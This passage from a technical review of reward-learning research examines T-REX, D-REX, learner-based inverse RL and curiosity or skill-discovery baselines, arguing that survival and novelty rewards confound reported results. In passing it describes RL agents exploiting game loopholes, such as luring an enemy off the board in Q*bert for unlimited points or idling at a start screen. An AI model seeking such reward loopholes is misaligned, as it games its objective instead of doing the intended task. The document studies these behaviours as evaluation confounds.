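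In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss. Brown and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which the recordings could explain. Even in the best one, the player lost by six points, so none of them showed what winning looks like. A 21–15 loss also usually takes longer than a 21–0 loss, so a game's length would be a good guide to its rank.

The agent's Q*bert score was about 40 times that of the best recording because it had found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board. None of the recordings show this behaviour, and the learned reward was a poor predictor of the true score, so it is hard to credit the agent's success to accurately inferring the demonstrator's goal.

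In Hero, the player has to find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies, and T-REX scored zero. The demonstrator was also a PPO agent and scored 13,235, so the learned reward is a more likely cause of the failure than the training algorithm. T-REX also did worse than the best demonstrator in two similar games when Brown and colleagues gave it recordings of human novices. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pacman, where the best novice scored 1,360. With novice recordings of Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, it beat the best novice by a wide margin.

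### The control that is missing

Brown and colleagues have a good case that the learned rewards contain real information. A ranking rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which demonstrations alone can't do. Their many comparisons also force the network to find features that correlate with better performance, not just with the demonstrator. In several tasks, the learned reward predicted the returns of trajectories that were much better than any it had trained on. T-REX outperformed two imitation methods in seven of the eight games. The control cost alone did not make the robots move forward, so something in the learned reward must have produced the movement.

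A reward for a generic skill, such as keeping the torso high or moving the legs in a coordinated rhythm, could still fit the ranking quite well.

The control-cost experiment doesn't test this rival explanation, because the control cost doesn't reward a robot for staying up. Brown and colleagues would have needed to add a positive constant to the same control cost and measure how far the robots travelled. Without that measurement, we can't tell how much of the distance came from the ranking and how much from an incentive to stay up. For HalfCheetah, which has no early termination, a reward for speed in either direction would be a more useful comparison.

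### Working backwards from a learner's updates

T-REX assumes only that later behaviour is better. An observer who also knows how the learner updates its policy can infer much more. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the learner makes soft policy improvements, meaning that after each update it chooses actions with probabilities

π₂(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α)

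Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, including a bonus for acting unpredictably, and α sets the size of that bonus.

Taking logarithms turns the new policy's probabilities back into Q, apart from a term that depends only on the state. Q is the immediate reward plus the expected future return, so subtracting the future part leaves the reward. Jacq and colleagues proved that a single update reveals the reward up to the harmless shaping described in the previous section. This avoids the problem of checkpoints that improve at everything together, because the update shows how good every action is in every state, whereas a ranking gives only one comparison per pair of recordings. However, the observer has to know both policies exactly, as well as the discount factor, how the environment works, and α.

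In a small grid world where all of this was known, the learner scored 0.72 after one update from random behaviour. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest possible. When the observer saw only 1,000 actions after each update, agents trained on the recovered reward still outscored three of the four kinds of learner. The fourth, a Q-learning agent, scored 3.99 against the observer's 3.65, a gap smaller than the spread between runs.

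In their robot experiments, Jacq and colleagues observed PPO learners, which do not follow the assumed update rule. They scaled the scores so that the learner's first policy scored 0 and its last observed policy scored 1. Observers scored 1.40 on HalfCheetah, 1.53 on Ant and 1.54 on Reacher, where a robot arm has to reach a target. Reacher is a useful addition because moving vigorously doesn't bring the arm to its target.

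But each observer began as a copy of the learner's last policy, and the reward function also began as an imitation of the learner's last behaviour. Much of an observer's skill may therefore have come from copying. Jacq and colleagues ran no wrong-reward control, so we don't know how the same copies would have scored after further training on an uninformative reward.

The method failed on the Hopper, with a score of −0.99, meaning that the observer ended up about as far below the learner's first policy as the learner's last policy was above it. A learned reward doesn't automatically encourage survival, and Jacq and colleagues suggest that the learner's frequent early falls may have made lying on the ground look rewarding here.

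Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, make a different assumption, partly because real learners often get worse before they get better. In their method, LOGEL, the learner changes its policy parameters in the direction that most quickly increases its expected return. The reward is a weighted sum of features, so each update should be

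change in parameters = learning rate × (gradients of the features) × (reward weights)

The gradients describe how a small change in each parameter would affect each feature's expected total. If the observer knows everything else, it can find the weights by least squares, the same calculation that fits a line to data. If it has only trajectories, it first estimates the policies and learning rates.

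The calculation has a unique answer only if the features' gradients are different enough. If every update improves survival and progress in the same proportion, no amount of data can separate the two, as in the invented example of three checkpoints. The error bound that Ramponi and colleagues proved grows without limit as the gradients get closer to being proportional. But the gradients describe how each feature would respond to possible small changes in the policy, and those responses may differ even when the checkpoints improve at everything together.

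Ramponi and colleagues tested LOGEL on a grid world with five regions, each with its own reward, and recovered the reward weights for four kinds of learner, including some that do not follow gradients. Because the regions compete, this is good evidence that the method can identify a specific goal. The researchers also report success on Reacher and the Hopper, with observers that started from the learner's initial policy instead of a copy of its last policy.

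The Hopper test is much less informative than the grid world. The reward had only two features, the robot's displacement since the previous step and the size of its actions. A reward for survival wasn't among the options, so the method couldn't have chosen it by mistake. Half of all possible pairs of weights reward forward movement, so a random guess would often have gotten the direction right. Ramponi and colleagues compared LOGEL with Jacq and colleagues' method, which again failed on the Hopper, but their main experiments include no wrong-reward control.

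Later methods differ in what the observer can see. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses only states and actions, but assumes the learner makes gradient updates with a small, known learning rate. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), the observer sees the successive parameter estimates of several gradient learners and reconstructs the reward as a function of those parameters. *TROFI* (2025) keeps T-REX's loss and uses the learned reward to label a fixed dataset. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives a counterexample, with one state and three actions, to the loss that T-REX and D-REX share.

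### What a learner's mistakes reveal

How much an observer can infer from watching a learner depends partly on the learner's regret, the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best action. According to the theory in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021), when a learner chooses repeatedly between two options, the error in the observer's estimate of the reward is inversely proportional to the square root of the regret, so four times as much regret would halve the error. A learner that settles quickly on the better option gives the observer little chance to find out how much worse the other one is.

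*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies learners whose average regret per step shrinks to zero. An observer can do almost as well as such a learner by copying its most recent action in each state, but has no general guarantee of learning anything else about the reward. The proof uses a learner that always takes the same action. This learner might be following a reward function that rewards only that action or one that rewards every action equally, since its behaviour is optimal under both.

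The second of these is a trivial reward. The example is extreme, since a learner that never changes its behaviour isn't visibly learning, and one that tried and abandoned other actions would reveal more. But the result means that assuming only that the learner eventually does well doesn't guarantee that an observer can recover the full reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a much better result for learners that keep making mistakes in a regular way. Suppose a learner chooses between two actions with probabilities proportional to exp(reward). If it eventually takes one action 73% of the time and the other 27%, the difference between their rewards is log(73/27), or about 1. By counting actions, an observer can recover the differences between all the rewards, and the observer's average error shrinks to zero if the learner's own estimates improve quickly enough.

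In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model, inferring a goal by watching a learner improve requires the learner to try every action and the observer to know how strongly rewards affect the learner's choices. The researchers acknowledge that the model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, and their results are purely theoretical.

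## Experiments in video games with a reward for staying alive or for novelty

T-REX's Atari experiments had no wrong-reward control. Brown and colleagues included one in their next paper, on D-REX, by training agents on seven Atari games with a reward of +1 for every time step. These agents used no demonstrations or rankings, but in three of the games they beat the best demonstration that D-REX had learned from.

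### How D-REX makes its own rankings

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) needs demonstrations, but nobody has to rank them. It has four steps:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions, a technique called behavioural cloning.
2. Make the copy act at random some of the time. In the Atari experiments, the probability of a random action was 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and Brown and colleagues recorded 20 games at each level.
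3. Rank the recordings with less noise above those with more, and fit a reward function with T-REX's loss.
4. Train a new agent on that reward with PPO.

The method assumes that a noisier copy plays worse. Brown and colleagues checked this by plotting the copy's true score against the noise level, and the score fell fairly steadily to the level of random play. Anything that becomes rarer as noise increases is then probably something the demonstrator wanted. However, a player who presses random buttons also dies sooner, so a reward for survival could fit much of the ranking.

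The demonstrations for each game were ten recordings of partly trained PPO agents. Brown and colleagues hid the score, the number of lives and other revealing parts of the screen, such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest and the car's position in Enduro. As in T-REX, the piece from the less noisy recording in each training pair never started earlier than the other piece, and the learned reward passed through a sigmoid before it reached the agent.

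Brown and colleagues worried that the sigmoid alone might be enough to do well on Atari games, because it makes every reward positive and players in these games usually try to stay alive as long as possible.

### The live-long baseline

To find out, they replaced the learned reward with a constant +1 and kept the rest of the set-up the same. They call this the live-long baseline. The table compares it with D-REX, the copied policy and the best demonstration.

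| Game | Best demonstration | Behavioural cloning | D-REX | Live-long | Live-long as a share of D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,268.6 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 | 77% |
| Breakout | 59 | 29.75 | 94.7 | 68.85 | 73% |
| Enduro | 134 | 83.4 | 247.9 | 0 | 0% |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 | – |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,013.75 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.75 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 | 0.1% |
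| Space Invaders | 930 | 426.5 | 1,122.5 | 624 | 56% |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in every game except Pong, but live-long also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. In those three games, outperforming the demonstrator doesn't show that a method inferred what the demonstrator wanted, because an agent can do it without any information about the demonstrator. In Space Invaders, live-long fell short of the best demonstration but beat the demonstrations' average score of 538.5.

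Comparisons with other imitation methods have the same weakness. Live-long outscored both behavioural cloning and GAIL in all four of these games, so a new method that beats those two methods there may have learned only to survive.

Subtracting the control's score from D-REX's gives a rough measure of what the learned reward added. In Beam Rider, D-REX finished 5,004 points above the best demonstration and the live-long control finished 3,367.5 above it, so about two thirds of the improvement required no learned reward. That share was three quarters in Q*bert and a little over a quarter in Breakout. The ranking may well have helped in all three games, but by much less than D-REX's full gain over the demonstrator.

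Live-long also exceeded the reference scores that *Dynamic Memory-based Curiosity* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists for a human player, which are 30.5 in Breakout and 13,455 in Q*bert.

In Pong, live-long did better than D-REX, although both lost on average. The copied policy won by 8.6 points, so D-REX's learned reward led to much worse play than imitating the demonstrator.

### Where staying alive was not enough

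The best evidence for D-REX comes from Enduro and Seaquest, where live-long scored almost nothing. Brown and colleagues explain that in these two games an agent can make the episode last arbitrarily long by doing nothing. An agent rewarded only for staying alive therefore has no incentive to play.

D-REX's Enduro agent overtook 248 cars on average, about three times as many as the average demonstration, so its learned reward must have encouraged something beyond survival. Brown and colleagues' explanation differs slightly from the Farama Foundation's account of the rules, in which a first-day quota of 200 cars would limit how long an idle car can last. Live-long would also fail under that rule, since overtaking would gain the agent no time until it could meet the quota.

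The Seaquest result is less impressive. D-REX averaged 801 points, compared with 720 for the best demonstration and about 42,000 for the human player in Gao and colleagues' list. Its worst play scored 800 and the standard deviation was 4.4, which fits 19 plays at 800 and one at 820. The agent had learned to score, but such uniform results suggest a fixed routine that nearly always ended at the same point.

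Brown and colleagues conclude that D-REX doesn't simply reward longer episodes but also rewards behaviour that follows the demonstrator's intention. They also cite maps of which parts of the screen affect the learned reward, which a later section examines. The scores are good evidence that D-REX does more than reward longer episodes. But the comparison with live-long can't show that D-REX rewards following the demonstrator's intention, because a constant reward is only one of many that contain no information about the demonstrator. For example, live-long doesn't reproduce the preference for late screens that the starting-time rule could create. A closer control would keep that rule and the sigmoid but shuffle the noise levels before fitting the reward.

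The size of the gaps is also uncertain. For each game, Brown and colleagues trained three agents from different random seeds and reported the best agent's average score over 20 plays. They chose the best agent by its true score, which someone using D-REX on a new task would not have. If they did the same for live-long, as the identical set-up implies, neither method gains an advantage, but readers can't see how much the results vary between training runs. In Beam Rider, the gap of 1,636.5 points is smaller than the standard deviation of D-REX's score from play to play (2,221.9). The gap could still be real, because an average over 20 plays varies much less than a single score, but it could also be luck, because only the best run is reported for each method.

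In Q*bert, D-REX's agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, and Brown and colleagues left the game out of their average improvement. Live-long scored 20 times as much as the best demonstration, so it probably found the same loophole or a similar one. If so, an agent can find such a loophole just by trying to prolong the game.

### Teaching the reward that idleness is bad

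D-REX received one piece of help that live-long did not. Brown and colleagues found that without it, the learned reward often gave the agent a small positive amount just for being alive. The agent sometimes stayed at the start screen, collecting these rewards almost indefinitely instead of playing.

To prevent this, Brown and colleagues recorded four demonstrations per game in which the player did nothing for 500 steps, and ranked them below everything else. The network learned to give idle screens a low reward, which pushed the agent to act. They acknowledge that this puts some knowledge of the task into the reward, but argue that doing nothing is commonly worse than trying. They also note that doing nothing might be the best choice in a very risky situation.

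Live-long failed in Enduro and Seaquest because doing nothing was a good way to survive, whereas D-REX's extra demonstrations explicitly ranked doing nothing as the worst option. Some of D-REX's advantage in these games may therefore have come from what the researchers added rather than from the demonstrator. A fairer baseline would give +1 for each step on which the agent acts and 0 when it does nothing. An agent trained on this baseline might still drive badly in Enduro, where steering without accelerating also counts as acting, so the learned reward could well beat it. But the comparison would show how much of the gap comes from discouraging inaction.

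The start-screen problem is also evidence that the learned rewards did not accurately represent the demonstrator's goal, since an agent trained on an accurate reward would have had little reason to stay at the start screen. The noise ranking alone evidently did not prevent this, probably because even a copy that presses random buttons does something. The ranked recordings contained few examples of complete inactivity, so the network had little data from which to learn its value.

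### Curiosity without an end to the episode

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested a different generic reward and tried to take away the direct incentive to survive. They trained agents on 48 Atari games without the score, using only curiosity, which they defined as prediction error. A network f predicts what the agent will see next, and the reward is

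‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

where xₜ is the current observation, aₜ is the action and φ turns the next observation into a shorter list of features. The reward is high when something happens that the network didn't expect. As the network improves, familiar events earn less and the agent has to look for new ones.

The researchers compared several choices of φ. One was a network with fixed random weights. Another, called inverse dynamics features, came from a network that they trained to infer the agent's action from the screens before and after it. This training encourages the features to describe things the agent can control.

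A squared error is never negative, so these agents would also have gained by surviving if death had ended the episode. Burda and colleagues warn that the end-of-episode signal can "leak information about the true reward function". Their example is Breakout, where a reward of +1 for each step alive is enough for a high score.

They therefore removed the signal. When a game ended, the agent started another one, and its estimate of future reward included reward from the new game.

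The agents still tended to avoid dying, because losing a game sent them back to opening screens they had seen many times, where the prediction error was low. So even when the training data does not mark the end of an episode, a novelty-seeking agent has an incentive to survive in a game that sends losing players back to the beginning.

Agents with inverse dynamics features scored higher than a random player in 75% of the games (36 out of 48), and agents with random features did so in 70%. A caption in the same paper gives 71% and 67% for the majority of the training period. Random play is a low standard, but in some games the agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score itself. In Super Mario Bros., an agent with a larger training set-up discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

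In Breakout, curiosity can produce a good score. Each time the ball hits the wall, it removes a brick and makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict. A curious agent is therefore rewarded for hitting bricks, which also earns points. If the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the complete wall, which is already familiar.

In Pong, the curious agent's games kept getting longer while its score levelled off, which Burda and colleagues take as a sign that it was maximising the number of bounces. When they let two curious agents play each other, the rallies became so long that they broke the Atari emulator.

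Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works because game designers introduce challenges in an order that guides the player through the task, so a player who looks for new things usually makes progress. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for example by scrambling the order of a game's levels. In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents could do worse than random play, either because exploring had little to do with the score or because they explored inefficiently.

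In an experiment outside Atari, a small change to the environment was enough to make a curiosity reward interfere with the intended task. Burda and colleagues trained agents to find a goal in a maze, with one reward for reaching it and another for curiosity, based on prediction error. They then added a television that the agent could switch to random channels. Because the pictures were unpredictable, the agent could keep earning the curiosity reward by changing channels. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

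None of these experiments involved reward learning, but they provide a control for it. If an agent trained on a learned reward scores well in Breakout, the relevant comparisons include an agent rewarded for novelty and one rewarded for staying alive. A reward network that only learned to give more reward for complicated walls of bricks could lead to a good score without representing the score.

### Different games suit different generic rewards

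Seeking novelty works badly in games where new things happen even if the player does nothing. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) studied the opposite reward, which is higher for more familiar states. The agent estimates the probability p(s) of each state s from what it has seen so far in the current episode, and receives a reward of log p(s) for reaching s. To keep this reward high, the agent has to control its surroundings.

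In Tetris, pieces pile up in more and more varied patterns unless the player clears them. The surprise-avoiding agent learned to play almost perfectly, without dying, and matched an agent trained on the true reward. In two versions of the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. Two novelty-seeking methods got worse over time in both games, and in Tetris they built new patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows.

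The true reward in this version of Tetris was −1 for dying and 0 otherwise, so survival was the whole task, which makes the result less surprising. It still shows that one generic reward can fail on a game that another solves, so a researcher who tried only novelty as a control would have concluded that Tetris was a demanding test.

Berseth and colleagues also measured which games are unstable in this way by comparing how varied the game states were under agents that avoided surprise, sought it or acted at random. In an unstable game, random play produces about as much variety as seeking novelty, and avoiding surprise greatly reduces that variety. By their measure, Assault and Space Invaders are unstable, and Gravitar and Berzerk are not. They expected surprise avoidance to do poorly on most Atari games, but it would be a sensible extra control for Space Invaders, which both T-REX and D-REX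 used.

For Enduro, a reward based on movement might be a harder baseline to beat than live-long. *Flow-based Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (2019) describes agents whose curiosity reward comes from motion on the screen. Its experiments without a game score or end-of-episode signal include Enduro and Seaquest. The paper notes that the motions of the other cars in Enduro are directly related to the final score. An agent attracted to unfamiliar motion would therefore have a reason to drive among those cars that is unrelated to a demonstrator's wishes.

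Training a new agent for every possible control takes a lot of compute. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020) uses less by calculating generic objectives from recorded play. Its recordings cover Breakout, Seaquest, Montezuma's Revenge and a Minecraft task, and the players include a random agent and one that does nothing. Researchers could use such recordings to look for generic objectives that rise with the true score before choosing which controls to train.

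### Matching an agent trained on the score

Reward-learning papers often compare their agents with one trained directly on the true reward, as Christiano and colleagues did. In video games, agents have matched that baseline without any feedback about the score, so a match there is not strong evidence that a method recovered the task.

In *Mega-Reward* (2019), agents were trained on 18 Atari games with a generic reward for controlling things in the game and with the displayed score hidden. They generally performed about as well as PPO trained on the real score, though they did well in some games and poorly in others. *Motif* (2023) reports that in NetHack, a complex dungeon game, an agent trained only on a reward fitted to a language model's preferences between game situations scored higher than agents trained to maximise the score directly.

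The *Motif* reward is nontrivial, because the language model ranked situations higher when they were likely to lead to discoveries and progress, but it doesn't reconstruct NetHack's scoring rule. An agent can do better with a different reward if that reward is easier to learn from, so outperforming an agent trained on the true reward doesn't show that a method has inferred the true reward.

In other games, agents trained on generic rewards fall much further short of the scores that are possible. The next table uses Gao and colleagues' results for their curiosity method and their reference scores for random and human players. The agents with access to the score also trained for twice as many steps.

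| Game | Random | Curiosity only | Curiosity and score | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 227.8 | 492.0 | 2,589.2 | 7,127.7 |
| Kangaroo | 52.0 | 739.0 | 10,760.0 | 3,035.0 |
| Ms Pacman | 307.3 | 602.4 | 2,752.4 | 6,951.6 |

Curiosity alone beat random play in all three games, so they would all count as successes by Burda and colleagues' measure. But the agent closed only about 4% of the gap between the random and human scores in Alien and Ms Pacman, and 23% in Kangaroo. A learned reward that produced 2,500 points in Alien would be hard to explain as this kind of curiosity.

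Better exploration methods can improve a control's performance. Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge without using the game's score, and it visited more than 20 rooms on average. The best published result for an earlier curiosity method was 17. Reaching the later rooms requires collecting keys, avoiding enemies and getting past traps, which is much of what playing the game well involves. A room count is not a score, so it can't be compared with T-REX's score of zero. The agent's reward stopped when the episode ended, which Guo and colleagues regard as a harder setting because the agent takes fewer risks. Because the reward was never negative, this also gave the agent a direct incentive to survive, so novelty may not explain the whole result.

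Without a task reward, the same method was much less successful on DM-HARD-8, a set of eight three-dimensional tasks in which the agent has to handle particular objects in the right order to reach an apple. The agent performed strongly on five of the tasks when curiosity was added to the task reward, but obtained any reward on only two with curiosity alone. An agent can do many new things with the objects in such a room, and few of them lead to the apple.

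A scoring rule can also make survival less valuable. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compares two novelty-seeking agents with one trained on a reward for achievements and health. That agent receives 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, 0.1 when it gains health, and −0.1 when it loses health. An achievement is therefore worth as much as ten gains in health, so an agent that only looked after itself would miss most of the available reward. An agent that sought new experiences might do better, because unlocking an achievement for the first time usually requires doing something new.

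## Experiments in simulated locomotion without the task reward

In several Atari games, an agent can do well without any information about the score. The Hopper, a simulated running robot, can also earn points without any incentive to run forward. Shah, who led the BASALT competition, wrote in a newsletter that a Hopper trained with a constant reward to stand still scores about 1,000 points, and gave this as a reason not to rely on the benchmark's own reward for evaluation.

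The competition paper by Shah and colleagues gives the same number without mentioning standing still. It cites Kostrikov and colleagues' experiment with an untrained discriminator and explains the result by saying that "surviving correlates well with obtaining reward". Neither paper describes how the robot moved.

### What 1,000 points can mean

Leaving out the tiny control cost, a Hopper's score is

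points = steps survived + 125 × metres travelled forward

Very different behaviours can therefore earn about the same score:

| Steps survived | Average speed | Distance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 m/s | 0 m | 1,000 |
| 500 | 1 m/s | 4 m | 1,000 |
| 333 | 2 m/s | 5.3 m | 999 |

The first row is the most plausible for an agent trained on a constant reward, because the agent gains nothing by moving. If it survived the full episode, a score of about 1,000 means it barely moved forward. But an agent that had only partly learned to balance could get the same average by lurching forward and falling. Publishing the episode lengths would show which happened.

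The number also depends on the step limit, which is a software setting. According to the version history in the documentation for Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, version 1 raised the limit for robot tasks to 1,000 steps. With a limit of 2,000 steps, standing still would earn 2,000 points.

The constant-reward agent outperformed behavioural cloning, but the comparison put cloning at a disadvantage. Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every 20th step of the expert's demonstrations, following earlier work that did this to make imitation harder. They note that cloning is competitive with GAIL when given the full demonstrations.

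### D-REX on the Hopper

Brown and colleagues' D-REX paper scored robots by return instead of distance, so the alive bonus counts towards the Hopper scores. The paper compared D-REX with the live-long baseline only on Atari games, so the best available substitute for Hopper is the score for standing still. The alive bonus is one point per step and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so any points above 1,000 must come from moving forward.

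| Hopper agent | Average score | Most that not falling could contribute | Least possible average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 943.8 | 100% | None |
| Demonstrator | 1,029.1 | 97% | 0.2 m |
| D-REX | 2,072.0 | 48% | 8.6 m |
| GAIL | 2,700.2 | 37% | 13.6 m |

D-REX's agent did more than stand still. It beat the best demonstration, which scored 1,167.9, by 77%. Subtracting the 1,000 survival points from both scores makes the improvement look larger, since D-REX then has 1,072 points against the demonstration's 168, more than six times as many.

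However, GAIL scored higher still, although it is trained only to imitate. It may have copied the demonstrator's hop and fallen less often. A demonstrator hopping at 2 metres per second and falling after 343 steps would score 1,029, while an imitator hopping at the same speed for 900 steps would score 2,700. Better balance alone could then account for the whole improvement.

Whether this happened depends on what the demonstrations looked like. Brown and colleagues describe the demonstration for each robot as a single trajectory of 1,000 steps. If that was one unbroken episode, the Hopper demonstrator hardly moved, and GAIL must have learned to travel much farther than the demonstrator did. But the Hopper's average and best demonstration scores differ, which suggests that the demonstration consisted of several shorter episodes.

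D-REX's scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,574.2 compared with 692.3 for GAIL. An agent that scored 500 in half its episodes and about 3,650 in the other half would have roughly D-REX's average and standard deviation. Such an agent would have learned to hop fast but not reliably, which is nearly the opposite of learning only to survive.

How Brown and colleagues prepared the training data may also have led the reward network to favor survival. For the robots, they compared pieces of recordings up to 50 steps long, with no minimum length. A Hopper that acts mostly at random falls quickly, so its recordings may have been too short to contain full-length pieces. The less noisy piece would then often be the longer one, and a network could rank many pairs correctly by giving every step the same positive reward.

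The locomotion experiments normalised the learned reward with its running mean and standard deviation, and did not use the sigmoid that made every reward positive in the games. If the normalisation subtracted the mean, it would have removed most of any constant bonus before the agent received it.

### HalfCheetah and the choice of the best run

HalfCheetah gives better evidence for D-REX because the robot gets no reward for surviving. The demonstration scored 187.7 and D-REX averaged 972.9, while GAIL scored 85.2 and behavioural cloning −115.9. Each metre forward adds 20 points and the control cost can only lower the score, so D-REX's agent ran at least 48.6 metres forward on average.

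This result rules out survival as the explanation, but not a reward for speed in either direction. As in the games, Brown and colleagues trained three agents and reported the one with the best true return. Suppose the learned reward ignored direction and each agent was equally likely to run forward or backward. There would be a 7/8 chance that at least one of the three ran forward, and choosing by true return would then pick a forward runner. HalfCheetah's front and back are different, so the real odds would not be exactly even, but this selection could still produce a forward runner from a learned reward that ignored direction.

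Shah raises the related concern that researchers often tune a method's settings until the true reward is high, which they couldn't do on a task that has no true reward. Published scores may therefore overestimate how well the methods would work in practice.

Reporting all three runs would help. If the agent ran forward in all of them, a reward that ignores direction would be much less plausible, especially if an agent rewarded for speed in either direction often ran backward.

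### When the alive bonus prevents running

Agents trained on the true reward can also get stuck standing still. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) trained linear policies on the running robots. Its algorithm makes small random changes to a policy's parameters, measures the return of each changed version, and moves the parameters towards the versions that did better.

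Mania and colleagues found that the alive bonus often led this search to policies that stood still for the full 1,000 steps. This is probably because small changes to a standing policy tend to leave the robot standing or make it fall, so few of them look like improvements. The team subtracted the bonus from the reward during training.

Even the true reward can produce an agent that stands still, so standing still doesn't prove that the learned reward is bad. Balance still helps without the bonus, because a robot that falls early covers little ground.

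### Skills learned without a task reward

A constant reward gives an agent no reason to move, but other rewards that contain no information about the task can teach it to run. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a method called DIAYN, which trains one policy to perform many different skills and rewards it for making each skill easy to tell apart from the others.

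At the start of an episode, the software draws a skill number z at random and gives it to the policy. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state s and estimates the probability q(z|s) that the robot is performing skill z. The reward is

log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill in the first place. With 50 equally likely skills, a discriminator that knows nothing gives each of them a probability of 1/50, and the reward is zero. If it becomes certain of the right answer, the reward rises to log 50, or about 3.9. Each skill therefore earns more by visiting states that the other skills avoid. DIAYN also rewards the policy for acting unpredictably, so that the skills explore widely while remaining distinguishable.

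Running is one way for a skill to be distinguishable from others. On HalfCheetah, some skills ran forward, some ran backward and some did flips. On the Hopper, some hopped forward and others backward. Eysenbach and colleagues scored the finished skills with the benchmark's reward. The scores varied widely, and many skills on these two robots scored highly. Some skills also solved two simpler benchmarks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley.

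Subtracting log p(z) also gives the agent an incentive to survive, because it makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance. Eysenbach and colleagues note that researchers can drop this term for tasks where finishing early is desirable. Keeping or dropping it is a small choice, but it gives the agent some information about the kind of task it faces.

A robot doesn't have to go anywhere to be distinguishable. It could hold its leg at one of 50 slightly different angles. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) designed *METRA* to produce skills that lead to more distant states. It learns a function φ that places each state at a point in an abstract space, with consecutive states at most a distance of 1 apart. Each skill z is a direction in that space, and the reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

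(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do in reward shaping, leaving

(φ(final state) − φ(starting state))·z

To collect a high return, the agent must end up far from its starting point in the direction z, so an agent that stands still earns nothing, however long it survives. Each step covers a distance of at most 1, so points that are far apart in this space must also be many steps apart in the environment. A robot on open ground can do this by travelling. Park and colleagues report that METRA learned from camera images varied ways of moving around for a simulated quadruped and a humanoid.

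### Choosing a skill

These methods produce running forward alongside many other behaviours. A high HalfCheetah score for the best of 50 DIAYN skills therefore depends on using the benchmark's reward to pick that skill. A reward-learning paper that used skill discovery as a control would need to report both the best skill's score, which shows what an agent can learn to do without the task reward, and the average score across skills, which shows what to expect without any knowledge of the goal.

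Six yes-or-no answers are enough to select one of 50 skills. If a robot can already run forward and backward, one comparison between two video clips is enough to choose the direction. A reward-learning method may therefore need to learn only a little about the demonstrator to get a high score, if its training leads the agent to these behaviours anyway.

The learned reward may still be useful, since a person would want it to select the right skill. But the benchmark offers few plausible alternatives, so it is a weak test of that ability. Shah argues, about both the games and the robots, that an environment designed to test whether an algorithm can work out the goal should contain many possible goals.

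### Fixed-length episodes

The most direct way to prevent an agent from learning to survive through a constant reward is to stop ending episodes early, because the agent then receives the same total reward whatever it does. Christiano and colleagues did this in their robot tasks, and the environment collection *seals* offers versions of the standard robots whose episodes continue after a fall.

Fixing the episode length changes the training but not necessarily the grading. If the true reward still includes the alive bonus, a Hopper that happens to learn to stand still can score 1,000 in a fixed-length episode. Grading by distance, as Brown and colleagues did for T-REX, removes those points. But if training episodes can still end early, a positive learned reward will encourage the agent to survive, and surviving makes it easier to travel far. An experiment therefore needs both fixed-length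 training episodes and grading by distance.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) instead kept early termination in *DERAIL* to measure its effects. They built small diagnostic tasks, each testing for one possible weakness of a reward-learning or imitation method. Two of the tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, have the same three states. The agent can move back and forth between the first two until ten steps have passed, or enter the third and end the episode. Each step has a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−.

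Freire and colleagues trained each algorithm 15 times on demonstrations from an optimal policy. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third did the reverse. All three implement the same method, so testing on only one of the tasks would have made some look very good and others very bad. The researchers conclude that scores are "spuriously high" on tasks where an algorithm's bias towards long or short episodes suits the objective.

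One of the implementations that favoured long episodes came from Stable Baselines, a library derived from OpenAI Baselines. Brown and colleagues used the GAIL code from OpenAI Baselines for their robots, so their agent may have had the same bias. That would help explain why it scored so much higher than the Hopper demonstrator it was copying.

Freire and colleagues also tested an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method of learning from comparisons. On the EarlyTerm tasks, its agents' performance ranged from random to expert. The implementation compared trajectory segments of equal length, and since every step earned the same reward, every comparison was a tie. The reward network therefore kept its random initial values throughout training. Some agents still matched the expert because those values happened to have the right sign.

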